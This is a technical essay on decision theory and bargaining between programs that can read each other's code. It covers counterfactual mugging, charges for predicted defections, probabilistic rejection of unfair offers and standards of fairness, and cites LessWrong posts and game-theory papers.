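### Two games in a row

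Alice and Bob begin with the machines. Each either puts in $100, which sends $200 to the other, or keeps the money. A fair coin flip then determines who proposes a division of $1,000 and who accepts or rejects it.

Alice puts her money in. In the division, if she is the proposer, she offers Bob $500 if he put his money in too and $300 if he kept it. If Bob is the proposer, she accepts no less than $500 in the first case and $700 in the second. By keeping his money, Bob gains $100 at the machines and then loses $200 in the division, so over the two games he gets $500 instead of $600.

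Alice ends with $600 whether or not Bob cooperates. If he defects, she loses the $200 that her machine would have paid out, but the larger share she then demands makes up exactly that amount. Together they leave with $1,200 if both cooperate and $1,100 if only Bob defects, because he keeps $100 that would have become $200 for Alice. Under Alice's policy, Bob bears the whole $100 loss.

Alice can do this because she has leverage, meaning she can give or withhold something Bob wants depending on what he does. The most she can take from him is his half of the sum they are dividing. Bob gains $100 by defecting, so to deter him, his half must be more than $100 and the sum more than $200. To recover her full loss, she needs a sum of at least $400.

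Without a second game, she would have no leverage. Even in a dilemma repeated 100 times, where constant cooperation would earn each player $10,000, the standard analysis predicts that they earn nothing. Neither can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Neither then loses anything by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Adding a division at the end blocks this reasoning, provided that the division can end in more than one way.

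Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a long enough series of games has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any achievable result that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. In these equilibria, no player makes a threat they would be unwilling to carry out. The prisoner's dilemma by itself doesn't meet the conditions, because mutual defection is its only equilibrium.

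If Alice and Bob expected to play the ultimatum game by the textbook method, with the proposer taking $999, each would average $500 from the division regardless of what happened at the machines, so both would defect. For Bob to cooperate, he has to believe that Alice will offer him $500 even though he would accept $1, and that she will hold out for $700 even if rejecting his offer would cost her money. People may find it hard to convince each other of this, but a program can show its policy in its code.

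### Replacing the sequence with a coin

In the counterfactual version, Alice and Bob submit programs before a coin toss selects the one branch the programs will play. In the division branch, each program works out from the other's code what the other would have done in the dilemma, and adjusts its demand accordingly.

Game theorists call two moves simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one moves an hour before the other. By the same standard, one move comes after another if the player making it can find out what the other player does and respond. The division comes after the dilemma in this sense, although the programs never play both, because a program in the division can work out what the other would have done in the dilemma. A program in the dilemma has no code from which to work out how the division would go.

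Suppose the coin is fair and both programs would cooperate in the dilemma. Each gets $100 in one branch and $500 in the other, an average of $300. Now suppose Bob submits a program that would defect, and Alice's program ignores this and still divides the money equally. Her average falls to

0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $500 = $200

while Bob's rises to $350. To bring her average back to $300, Alice's program has to get another $200 in the division branch. It therefore demands $700, and Bob's average becomes

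0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $300 = $250

So he loses $50 on average by submitting a program that would defect.

Alice receives this compensation only when she has lost nothing. If the coin selects the dilemma and Bob's program defects, she loses $100 and nobody repays her. If the coin selects the division, she collects $700 from Bob's program, which has taken nothing from her. Bob could complain that she is charging him for something that didn't happen, much as the person Omega asks for $100 could complain that the reward branch didn't happen. But Bob's complaint is weaker, because he knew the rules when he chose his program.

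In the post, Alice's program always cooperates in the dilemma. A rule that both players can use also has to cover the case where the program making the demand would have defected itself:

```
def my_share(counterpart, p):
    charge = min(500, 200 * p / (1 - p))
    they_defect = would_have_defected(counterpart)
    I_defect = would_have_defected(my own code)
    if they_defect and not I_defect: return 500 + charge
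    if I_defect and not they_defect: return 500 - charge
    return 500
```

Here p is the probability of the dilemma branch, so the charge is $200 for a fair coin. If both programs use this rule and predict correctly, their shares always add up to $1,000. Under a simpler rule that charged for every defection, two defecting programs would each demand $700 and fail to agree.

With a fair coin, the rule gives these average payoffs, with Alice's first:

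| | Bob's program would cooperate | Bob's program would defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program would cooperate** | $300, $300 | $300, $250 |
| **Alice's program would defect** | $250, $300 | $250, $250 |

When the money is divided by this rule, each player averages $300 by submitting a program that would cooperate and $250 by submitting one that would defect, whatever the other player submits. The rule therefore reverses the ordinary dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does.

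### How the charge depends on the odds

The charge can be derived for any p from the post's payoffs. If both programs would cooperate, Alice expects $100p + $500(1 − p). If Bob's program would defect and she adds a charge c to her share, she expects −$100p + ($500 + c)(1 − p). These are equal when

c = $200p / (1 − p)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of the dilemma branch against the division branch. When the dilemma is likely and the division unlikely, Alice has to recover a likely loss from an unlikely payment, so the charge has to be large. With a fair coin the odds are even and the charge is $200, the same as when they play the two games in sequence. The post acknowledges that the two charges match only because the coin is fair.

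Deterring Bob takes less. Defecting gains him $100 with probability p and costs him c with probability 1 − p, so it leaves him worse off when

c > $100p / (1 − p)

This is half of full compensation. With a full charge, he loses $100p on average by defecting. For a fair coin, that is the $50 found above.

| Probability of the dilemma (p) | Full compensation | Charge at which Bob breaks even | Bob's share after full compensation |
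|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | $22 | $11 | $478 |
| 1/4 | $67 | $33 | $433 |
| 1/2 | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| 2/3 | $400 | $200 | $100 |
| 5/7 | $500 | $250 | $0 |
| 4/5 | $800 | $400 | Impossible |
| 5/6 | $1,000 | $500 | Impossible |

Alice already gets $500 from a cooperative Bob, so she can add at most another $500, and full compensation is possible only up to p = 5/7 (about 0.71). The post puts the limit of her leverage at p = 5/6 (about 0.83), where full compensation reaches $1,000, the whole sum. That is the right limit for deterrence, because Bob's break-even charge reaches $500 there, but the post reaches it by comparing the wrong two amounts.

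Between these limits, Alice can deter Bob but can't fully protect herself. At p = 0.8, each expects $180 if both programs would cooperate. If Bob's program would defect, Alice's can demand the whole $1,000. This lowers Bob's expected payoff to $160, so he has a reason to cooperate. If he defects anyway, Alice expects only $120. At p = 0.9, even a demand for the whole $1,000 wouldn't deter Bob, because he expects $180 by defecting and $140 by cooperating.

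A larger sum would restore Alice's leverage. To deter Bob, the sum has to be more than $200p / (1 − p), and to compensate Alice fully, it has to be at least twice that. At p = 0.9, these amounts are $1,800 and $3,600.

This analysis relies on the post's explicit assumption that a dollar is worth the same to each player in both branches. The assumption matters more for people who aren't rich. Suppose Bob's utility is the logarithm of his wealth, so each extra dollar matters less the more he has. If he starts with $1,000 and the coin is fair, he breaks even at a charge of $125 instead of $100. If he starts with $100, he breaks even at $200, so a charge that would exactly compensate a wealthy Alice no longer gives him a reason to cooperate. He would be much poorer in the dilemma branch than in the division branch, so the $100 he could save there is worth more to him.

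Alice's claim changes for the same reason. If her utility is also logarithmic and she starts with $1,000, she would need about $333 in the division branch to make up for Bob's defection. The players would then have to agree on how to measure her loss as well as how to divide the money.

The rule extends easily to a counterpart that chooses at random, provided utility is linear in money. If Bob's program would defect with probability q, Alice's expected loss is q times what it would be if he were certain to defect, and so is the charge. With a fair coin, if Bob's program defected in 30 of 100 runs, Alice's program would charge him 30% of $200, or $60, and leave him $440. The standard error of that charge is about $9.

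### The charge as a debt

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, a follow-up to the 2024 post, treats a defection against a cooperator as creating a debt. It borrows two ideas from law, restitution for a gain made at another's expense and damages for a loss caused to another. These correspond closely to the two amounts in the table. Bob gains $100 by defecting and Alice loses $200, so restitution would be $100 and damages $200, each multiplied by the odds of the dilemma. Restitution alone leaves Bob indifferent between the two choices, so deterring him takes slightly more.

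The follow-up argues that the response to a wrong should aim to repair the harm and prevent more of it, without trying to hurt the person responsible. This limits how much Alice should charge Bob. With a fair coin, she could take his entire share, which would reduce his average to $100. But a $200 charge already compensates her fully and leaves him worse off for defecting, so any further penalty would benefit neither of them if the charge works as intended.

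Charging for the harm also lets Bob keep his money when that is better overall. Suppose a faulty machine sent Alice only $60 for every $100 Bob put in. With a fair coin, full compensation for a defection would be $60, so Bob would gain $20 on average by keeping his $100 and paying the compensation. He should keep the money, because putting it in the machine would destroy $40.

A commenter objected that compensation isn't always enough. A thief who is rarely caught, and only has to return what he stole when he is, will go on stealing. The same is true of predicted defections. If Alice's program detects only half of the programs that would defect, and never wrongly accuses one that would cooperate, it has to charge $400 to recover her average loss of $200, which overcharges each defector it detects.

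The same commenter said that the follow-up leaves out power, because it relies on games where the wronged party can enforce a fair result. The post's author largely agreed. If Alice alone decides how to divide $100, and nothing outside the game influences her, a selfish Alice keeps it all, even if she owes Bob a share, because she needs nothing from him.

Another objection was that people have no common standard of fairness. The author answered that even selfish parties can often settle on an equal division because it is the obvious compromise. That seems reasonable for Alice and Bob, whose positions are identical before the coin toss, but less so for parties who have contributed different amounts.

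The formula for the charge doesn't depend on the standard they choose. If Alice were entitled to $600 from a cooperative Bob, she would still need another $200 to make up for his defection at even odds. But Bob's ordinary share would be only $400, so the most she could charge him would be lower. The parties can therefore agree on the charge for a defection while disagreeing about how to divide the money when nobody defects.

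A later post in the series, *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks*, extends the approach to many linked games, where parties use later decisions as leverage over earlier ones. Its main example is a peace treaty. Walking away from an unfair offer is dangerous if the alternative is war, even though it may be a good way to bargain over money. The post suggests that a guaranteed but unfair peace might be better than a 96% chance of a fair one and a 4% chance of war, if the disadvantaged side can recover its losses in later trade negotiations. Alice likewise doesn't have to prevent a defection at the machines, because she can treat it as a debt to collect later.

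### Matching the roles to counterfactual mugging

The bargaining game contains a small counterfactual mugging. In the dilemma branch, Bob's program can give up $100 but gains nothing there by doing so, because what Alice's machine sends Bob doesn't depend on what his program does. In the division branch, Bob's program gets $200 more if Alice's program predicts that it would have given up the $100.

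| Counterfactual mugging | Bargaining between programs |
|---|---|
| Omega | Alice's program in the division branch |
| The person who may pay | Bob's program |
| Asking branch | Dilemma branch |
| Paying Omega $100 | Putting $100 in the machine |
| Reward branch | Division branch |
| $10,000 for someone who would have paid | $500 instead of $300 for a program that would have cooperated |

The calculation from *Counterfactual Mugging* then gives Bob

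0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $200 = $50

which is the difference between his averages of $300 and $250. The game is symmetrical, so Alice's program faces the same choice and Bob's program plays Omega for it.

The match is imperfect because Alice, unlike Omega, has a stake in the payment. Omega gives up $4,950 on average to every person who would pay it, and Nesov's problem gives no reason for it to do so. Alice rewards cooperation because Bob's $100 becomes $200 for her, and her loss determines the size of the reward. Each payment into a machine also leaves the two players $100 richer in total, while a payment to Omega only moves money between the parties.

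This stake also makes the bargaining version less vulnerable to the objection about No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega. A counterpart in the bargaining game has an obvious reason to reward programs that would have sent it $200, but not programs that would have kept the money. Bob might still meet someone who rewards defectors, but he can estimate how likely that is from what people generally want.

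Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, but Alice has a motive to cheat. She would profit by announcing that Bob's program would have defected when it wouldn't have. Bob's program needs a way to check her claim. It has its own code, so it can run itself on the input for the dilemma and compare the answer with Alice's. It can also read her program to see how that program reached its conclusion.

The bargaining game also demands much more accurate prediction, because its reward is only twice the payment instead of a hundred times. With a fair coin and a $200 charge, the condition for paying a fallible Predictor becomes

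(a − b) × $200 > $100

where a and b are the probabilities that Alice's program predicts a defection from a program that would defect and from one that would cooperate. So a must exceed b by more than 50 percentage points. If the program is equally accurate about both kinds of counterpart, it has to be right more than 75% of the time, compared with 50.5% in counterfactual mugging.

Mistakes also cost cooperative programs money. If Alice's program is right 90% of the time, a Bob who would cooperate still pays the charge in a tenth of divisions, so his average falls from $300 to $290. A Bob who would defect escapes the charge equally often and averages $260 instead of $250. The incentive to cooperate therefore shrinks from $50 to $30. Alice could restore it with a larger charge, but she would then take more from the cooperators she misjudges.

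### Sharing with those who would have shared

The closest published experiment uses a game with even less room for bargaining. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), a dictator either splits a sum equally with a recipient, who has no say, or takes all of it. Each strategy was a short document in ordinary English, and the dictator's choice could depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played both roles against one another and against themselves.

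A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with recipients that would share with it if the roles were reversed, scored highest, at 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes scored 40.4. For each of these two, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Glass points out that the results also hold for the expected payoff from a single round chosen at random. In that version, a recipient that meets Mirror is never the dictator, so its payoff depends on a choice it never makes, as Bob's share does in the division branch.

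Conditional sharing required little sacrifice in this tournament. Glass used a sum of 60 and a logarithmic utility function, so a share was worth about five times as much to the receiver as to the giver. In Alice and Bob's game, a full charge at even odds is only twice what Bob gains by defecting. When Glass changed the payoffs so that a share was worth less to the receiver than to the giver, the strategy that always takes came to dominate a simulated population. Similarly, Alice can no longer deter Bob when p rises above 5/6, because the best reward she can offer is less than what he gives up by cooperating.

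Glass's results come from nine hand-picked strategies, and a different set could produce a different winner. The tournament also had a circular case when two copies of Mirror met, because both sharing and both taking are consistent. The language model chose sharing. Alice and Bob's rule avoids this problem as long as neither program's move in the dilemma depends on its prediction of the division.

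Two other strategies in the tournament judged recipients by how they would treat third parties, an approach the 2024 post also proposes for bargaining. If Bob owes Carol money, Alice could refuse any agreement that doesn't repay Carol. With a fair coin, Alice needs $200 of Bob's $500 share to cover a defection against herself, which leaves up to $300 of leverage she can use on Carol's behalf. Economists have described a similar effect among firms that compete in several markets: spare power to punish in one market can sustain collusion in another.

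Judging a program by how it would treat third parties is harder to get right. Of the two strategies that did this, Cooperation coalition took from anyone who would share with exploiters, and Chivalry took from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. An unconditional sharer also shares with exploiters, so each strategy's rule classed the other as a wrongdoer, and they took from each other although both were meant to support cooperation. Cooperation coalition would have come first if Chivalry had shared with it.

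Glass repeated the judging with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with the first model on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, respectively. The disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as subsidising exploiters. Programs that enforce others' debts would need to agree on such cases in advance, or they might charge each other.

### Planning ahead and deciding afresh

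Unlike Nesov's agent, Alice and Bob know about both branches before the toss, so they can plan for the dilemma while the division is still possible. Bob can calculate that a program that would cooperate earns him $300 on average, while one that would defect earns him $250. Submitting the first program causes Alice's program to find, when it reads the code, that Bob's would cooperate, so even a causal decision theorist would submit it.

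*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes the same point with a case of blackmail. A researcher who can predict a trading program considers releasing a virus that will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But a designer who follows the same theory will build a program that refuses, because then the researcher never releases the virus.

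Bob's forward planning depends on how likely he thinks Alice is to use the rule, because his program has no access to hers in the dilemma. Suppose he gives this a probability of k, and expects the programs to divide the money equally otherwise. Defecting gains him $100p on average, but it also costs him $200p on average if Alice uses the rule with full compensation. If k is above one half, he should submit a program that would cooperate, whatever the odds of the coin, up to the limit of 5/7. If almost nobody used conditional demands, a selfish author would have little reason to write a cooperative program.

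Updateless reasoning matters when a program decides for itself after the coin toss. Suppose Bob submits an updateful program. In the dilemma branch, it calculates that defecting earns $100 more, since the division won't take place, so it defects. In the division branch, Alice's program reproduces this calculation, predicts the defection and demands $700. Bob averages $250 because his program ignores the division when choosing whether to defect, even though that choice affects his share.

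An updateless program would still use the probabilities from before the toss. Under those probabilities, cooperating in the dilemma is worth $50 more on average, so the program would cooperate. Alice's program has to use the earlier probabilities too. Otherwise, the probability of the dilemma would be zero by the time the program set its demand, and with p = 0 the formula gives a charge of zero.

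Bob could avoid the issue by writing "cooperate" into his program for this particular dilemma, but that works only for a game he has foreseen. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an agent must be able to think of new possibilities, and its earlier self doesn't know enough to make every decision in advance. If Bob sends a program out to negotiate with strangers, it will face games he never considered, so he has to give the program a way of choosing that he would have approved of before each coin landed.

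A reader of Nesov's original post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. People can dispute this, since someone might hope to have a cooperative character and still make an exception today. A deterministic program can't make such an exception, because being the sort of program that cooperates in the dilemma just means returning "cooperate" when it receives that input. Alice's program checks for this output.

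Forward planning fails when the other side already has an older copy of the code. Soares and Fallenstein change their blackmail case so that the researcher has the program's original code and the program can rewrite itself afterwards. A program that follows causal decision theory will not rewrite itself to refuse, because a change now can't affect the copy the researcher is studying. It may even pay up to $49 million to avoid such a change, since it expects the blackmail to happen anyway and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher can predict this from the original code, and so releases the virus.

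The same thing could happen to Bob. Suppose Alice's program will judge his by a copy made last year, and his current program can still rewrite itself before the coin toss. If it considers only what a rewrite would cause, it will find that becoming cooperative loses $100 in the dilemma branch and changes nothing in the division branch. The old copy would reason the same way when its turn came, so Alice's program predicts that it would defect and demands more in the division branch.

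Choosing a policy before the toss doesn't solve this if the program still evaluates policies by their causal effects. The program also has to take into account, as functional decision theory recommends, that the old copy will reach whatever conclusion it reaches now. A simpler remedy, if Bob can arrange it, is to make sure that Alice's program reads the version of his program that will play.

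## What makes the other side accept the demand

Alice's program may conclude that Bob's would have defected and that Bob therefore owes her a $700 share, but it still has to get Bob's program to offer that much. If Bob is the proposer and his program offers $500, refusing would cost Alice $500 and couldn't win her a better offer later. Bob's program has no reason to offer $700 unless it predicts that hers would refuse $500 anyway.

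### Refusals that the other side can believe

People turn down low offers, even though it costs them money. *Ultimatum game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives results from experiments on dividing $10, in which responders accepted 96% of offers of $5, 79% of offers of $4 and 45% of offers of $3. At those rates, a proposer can expect $4.80 from offering $5, $4.74 from offering $4 and only $3.15 from offering $3. Responders were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%.

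A proposer in these experiments can only guess how a stranger will respond. In a July 2026 LessWrong discussion, *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, one commenter argued that if the proposer knows nothing about you, turning down $2 loses you the money and achieves nothing else.

Before making an offer, Bob's program can run Alice's program on every offer it might make and find that hers rejects low ones. As long as her code doesn't change in the meantime, her program can't accept a low offer when one arrives.

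The same credibility can support a greedy demand. Yudkowsky describes a responder that searches for a proof that some policy would earn it $10, then $9, and so on. Suppose it faces a proposer that makes whichever offer earns the proposer the most from that responder. The responder will prove that rejecting everything below $9 earns it $9. The proposer simulates the responder, finds that it accepts nothing less, offers $9 and keeps $1.

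If both sides submit programs that never give way, they may get nothing. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two assistants choosing a time for their owners to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the owners don't meet. If each owner expects the other's program to insist on its owner's favourite slot except against a program that never gives way, each should submit a program that never gives way. The two programs will then choose different slots. They can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because each owner had to choose a program without seeing the other's choice.

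### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Alice could write a program that refuses anything below her fair share. Bob would then have no reason to offer less, but if he thought her fair share was $499 and she thought it was $500, they would both get nothing.

Yudkowsky proposed a less wasteful principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which is to accept a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also ends up with less than you consider fair for them. In his example, you and another player play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. You get 12 each if you both always cooperate and 8 each if you both always defect. You think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks a fair result would be 11 for you and 13 for them. If you agreed to that, you would reward them for holding a standard that favours them. You can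 safely agree to 10 for you and 11 for them, because they would have got 12 by accepting your standard. Both of you still do better than if you had always defected.

In an ultimatum game, any offer that the responder accepts divides the whole $1,000, so an agreement can't leave both sides with less than their fair share. Yudkowsky's later solution, probabilistic rejection, gets around this by having the responder accept unfair offers at random. Suppose Alice thinks $500 each is fair and Bob's program proposes to keep $600. If hers accepted with probability 5/6, Bob would expect

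5/6 × $600 = $500

which is what a fair offer would have earned him. Her program therefore accepts with a slightly lower probability, such as 83%. Bob then expects $498 and Alice expects $332, whereas a certain refusal would leave them both with nothing.

The rule needs only a few lines of code, using the earlier function `my_share` to set the demand:

```
def chance_of_accepting(they_keep, counterpart, p):
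    their_fair_share = 1000 - my_share(counterpart, p)
    if they_keep <= their_fair_share: return 1
    return max(0, their_fair_share / they_keep - margin)
```

With a fair coin, Bob's fair share is $500 if his program would have cooperated in the dilemma and $300 if it would have defected. Alice's program accepts with these probabilities, less the small margin where it doesn't always accept:

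| Bob's program keeps | If it would have cooperated | If it would have defected |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | Always | Always |
| $400 | Always | 3/4 |
| $500 | Always | 3/5 |
| $600 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| $700 | 5/7 | 3/7 |

If Bob's program would have defected and it keeps $400, he expects just under $300, and he can't do better by keeping more. If his program would have cooperated, he can get $500, so the rule preserves the $200 difference that gives him a reason to cooperate.

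The margin may have to be larger if Bob can't read Alice's code clearly. Yudkowsky considers a responder that accepts $3 out of $10 with probability 70%, which leaves the proposer with an expected $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts with probability 90%, a proposer who can't tell the two types apart does better by offering $3 than $5.

In a comment on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a post that applies the rule to office life, one reader asked why a responder should stop at half. It could announce that it will accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it gets. The proposer's best offer would then be two-thirds of the money. But the responder would accept only 4/9 of the time, so out of $1,000 it would expect $296 and the proposer $148. Even a greedy responder would do better to demand two-thirds and accept that offer every time.

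The post's author had told an employer the probability of staying after each performance rating, including 90% for an average one. The author got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, though the author had offered to set up a verifiable random draw. Alice's program needs a similar verifiable draw, or Bob will suspect that the program never refuses, or that it refuses more often than it should.

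### What disagreement costs

Suppose Bob rejects the idea that he owes anything for a game nobody played. His program would have defected in that game, but it offers Alice $500. Her program calculates that she should get $700, so it accepts with probability just under 0.6. Each player expects about $300, so on average they lose about $400 of the $1,000.

Bob would also have got $300 by conceding, so defecting still lowers his average over both branches from $300 to about $250. Alice's compensation, however, disappears. Her average is

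0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $300 = $100

instead of the $300 she would have had if Bob had agreed to her demand. Probabilistic rejection can deter defection without the other side's agreement, but it can't make Alice whole.

Alice also has to enforce the charge when she is the proposer. If she offers Bob $300 and his program considers an equal split fair, it accepts with probability just under 5/7. She then expects almost $500, so she loses almost nothing by holding firm instead of offering him half. If she gave in whenever she was the proposer, Bob would get $500 in half the divisions and expect $300 in the rest. His average charge would be only $100, and at that level defecting costs him nothing at even odds.

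When Bob is the proposer, his program can reduce the expected loss from $400 to $200 without agreeing to Alice's claim. Bob can expect about $300 whether his program offers Alice $500 or $700, so it can choose between the two offers by tossing a coin. Alice would then get $700 half the time and an expected $300 the other half, an average of $500. Bob thinks she deserves that amount, so she gains nothing by having claimed more.

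In a comment on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed this kind of outcome, in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. Both players do at least as well as under Yudkowsky's proposal. Another commenter objected that a player then has no reason to be generous. Bob gets $300 however much he thinks Alice deserves, so if he even slightly wanted her to do badly, he would give her less. A small penalty for unfairness corrects this, which is an argument for keeping Yudkowsky's margin.

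*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns the 2013 idea into a general procedure. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The players then choose an outcome that is in every set and that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Such an outcome exists if each player has an acceptable response to anything the others do and those responses meet certain continuity conditions.

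One of its examples fits Alice and Bob's machines. Suppose each player thinks the other should always put money in, but that they themselves need to do so only 90% of the time. Each then claims $110 and allows the other $80, lowering that allowance by ten cents for every dollar their own earnings fall below $110. In the best result both accept, each puts money in about 77% of the time and earns about $77, instead of the $100 each would earn if both always put money in.

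Even a small chance of rejection may be too dangerous in disputes that could end in war. For these, DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial remedy they call renegotiation. Each program contains its usual bargaining strategy and a fallback for when the usual strategies clash. If both programs name the same fallback and it is better for both than the clash, they use it. The two assistants, for instance, could fall back on the third slot. Adding a fallback doesn't weaken either side's bargaining position, provided the other side bargains as it would have without the fallback.

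Under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each is willing to use a more flexible version of this method that guarantees them at least their worst result among all efficient deals. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) applies it to two countries disputing territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. The guarantee replaces that loss with a result of at least zero. It can't help Alice and Bob, because a player's worst efficient division of the $1,000 gives them nothing, the same as if they fail to agree.

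### What counts as a fair share

Game theorists also have more general standards of fairness than the equal split. John Nash's solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, proposed in 1975, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could gain. If a dollar is worth the same to both players however much they have, all three standards give $500 each.

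The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ if Bob starts with $100 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, while each dollar remains equally valuable to Alice. The Nash solution gives Bob about $342 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution about $362. Many people would call it unfair that Bob, the poorer player, gets less money than Alice. Both solutions give him less because the first few hundred dollars provide most of the benefit he could get from the whole sum.

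Alice and Bob may lose little by disagreeing about which formula to use. If Alice uses the Nash solution and Bob's program asks for the Kalai-Smorodinsky share, her program accepts with probability just over 97%, measured by Bob's utility. If his program asks for half the money, hers accepts about 83% of the time.

A participant in the July 2026 discussion argued that nobody can derive fairness from the payoffs alone. Alice wants to split some apples evenly, but Bob claims that each apple gives him two units of utility and her only one. His claim doesn't affect the division under Nash's formula or the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula, because both give the same result when all of Bob's utilities are doubled. But Bob might also say that he is hungrier, and Alice might answer that he is heavier. The players have to decide whether such facts matter before they can apply any formula.

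*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but expresses more confidence in probabilistic rejection, because it works fairly well even when the parties disagree about fairness. In the paper's example, each side demands $60 of $100. Firm refusals would leave both with nothing, while probabilistic rejection gives the proposer about $40 and the responder about $27 on average.

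### Whether an unplayed defection should change the split

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depend only on the possible deals and on what happens if no deal is made. In the division branch, neither depends on what Bob's program would have done in the dilemma, so both solutions give him $500. To justify a demand for $700, Alice has to apply her standard to the whole gamble before the coin toss, when a fair result would be an average of $300 each. An updateful Bob could reply that the toss is over and that only the $1,000 remains to be divided.

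He has good arguments for this view. Restitution and damages both require an actual gain or loss, and neither has occurred in the division branch. A driver also pays for liability insurance in years without an accident, but the insurer pays the victim if one happens, whereas nobody pays Alice if Bob's program defects in the dilemma.

Bob can also deny that keeping his own $100 would have wronged anyone. According to the justice post, some losses create no debt, such as those of a business whose customers leave for a better competitor. When someone profits at another's expense, the post suggests repaying the loss and splitting the remaining gain. If Bob had kept his money while Alice put hers in, he would have gained $200 and she would have lost $100. He would owe her $100 plus half of the remaining $100, or $150 instead of $200. At even odds, a charge of $150 would still deter him.

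Alice can answer that the charge gives both authors a reason to submit cooperative programs, which raises their averages from $250 to $300. Selfish authors who choose before the toss should therefore prefer the charge to always splitting the $1,000 equally.

That seems a good reason for the charge when both authors know about it in advance. If Bob had never heard of the rule when he wrote his program, the charge can't have influenced him, and insisting on it may destroy $400 on average. Alice might still insist to deter others who will read her code, but against Bob alone she would do better to accept an equal split.

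### Leverage and collateral

Alice's leverage works only on people and programs that respond to incentives. Suppose Bob's program always defects, offers $1 when it proposes, and refuses anything below $999. If Alice's program would cooperate, she loses $100 in the dilemma branch and gets almost nothing in the division branch, so she averages about −$50. She can't avoid this by checking his code first, because the dilemma is closed-source. If her program defected, she would at least never lose money.

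Cooperating first is therefore a bet that the other player will reciprocate, and it can be worth making if there is enough to win. In a dilemma repeated 100 times, a player who starts by cooperating risks $100 for a chance of $10,000, so a 1% chance that the other player will reciprocate throughout is roughly enough. For someone with $1,000 and logarithmic utility, the required chance is about 4.2%. Alice and Bob play the dilemma at most once, so Alice needs much more confidence in him.

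With collateral, Alice wouldn't have to trust Bob. Collateral is something both players value that Alice can take without Bob's consent if he fails to do his part. For example, Bob could leave a deposit with an escrow service, which would give it to Alice only if she put $100 in her machine and he kept his money. With a $100 deposit, she couldn't lose anything. A slightly larger one would also give Bob a reason to cooperate, and $200 would leave Alice as well off as if he had cooperated. The escrow service also protects Bob, because Alice can't take the deposit if he cooperates.

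The $1,000 can't serve as collateral because Bob can block any division of it, and it isn't available in the dilemma branch. If Alice alone controlled some other money that she normally shared with Bob, she could keep part of his share whenever he defected. But an escrow service that could see both moves and transfer a deposit would solve the dilemma by itself, and Alice wouldn't need to charge Bob in the division branch. Her conditional demand is most useful when no such service is available, but then she has to accept some risk.

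### Claims on behalf of others

Alice's program can use the same acceptance rule to collect a debt for someone else. Suppose Bob's program would have cooperated with hers, but Bob owes Carol $100. Alice's program reduces his fair share to $400 and asks for $500 for Alice and $100 for Carol. If Bob's program offers Alice $500 and Carol nothing, Alice's program accepts with probability just under 4/5. Bob expects just under $400, so he gains nothing by refusing to pay Carol.

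When Alice insists on Carol's $100 and Bob resists, she gives up about $100 of her own money on average. She might do this because Carol has agreed to do the same for her, or because she cares whether people treat Carol fairly. Since the money would go to Carol, Alice has less reason to invent or exaggerate the debt, unless she and Carol are working together.

Several people enforcing the same debt could charge Bob more than he owes. If Dave's program also demanded $100 for Carol, Bob would pay twice unless both programs could check a shared record. According to the justice post, this kind of coordination is one function of governments, which make it widely known what creates a debt, how large it is and how others will enforce it.

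Probabilistic rejection is unsuitable when a deal would help someone harm a third party. *Counterfactual Mechanism Networks* gives the example of selling iron to raiders who will make weapons from it. A seller who accepted their offer four times out of five would usually arm them, even if the bargain was poor for the raiders on average. The post recommends refusing to trade with them until they make a verifiable commitment to peace.

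## Mathematical coins and branches that depend on each other

So far, a coin toss has decided which game Alice's and Bob's programs play. Computers often produce "random" numbers from a formula instead, and a program with enough time could compute the result and determine which branch was real before choosing a move. This might also let it detect when another program was only simulating it.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

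In September 2009, Nesov described logical counterfactual mugging, in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega tells you it has just found the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000 if you are someone who pays when it is even. Before you learn the digit, you have no reason to think it is more likely to be even than odd, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, as it was with the coin. A digit that nobody involved has yet computed can therefore serve as a "logical coin".

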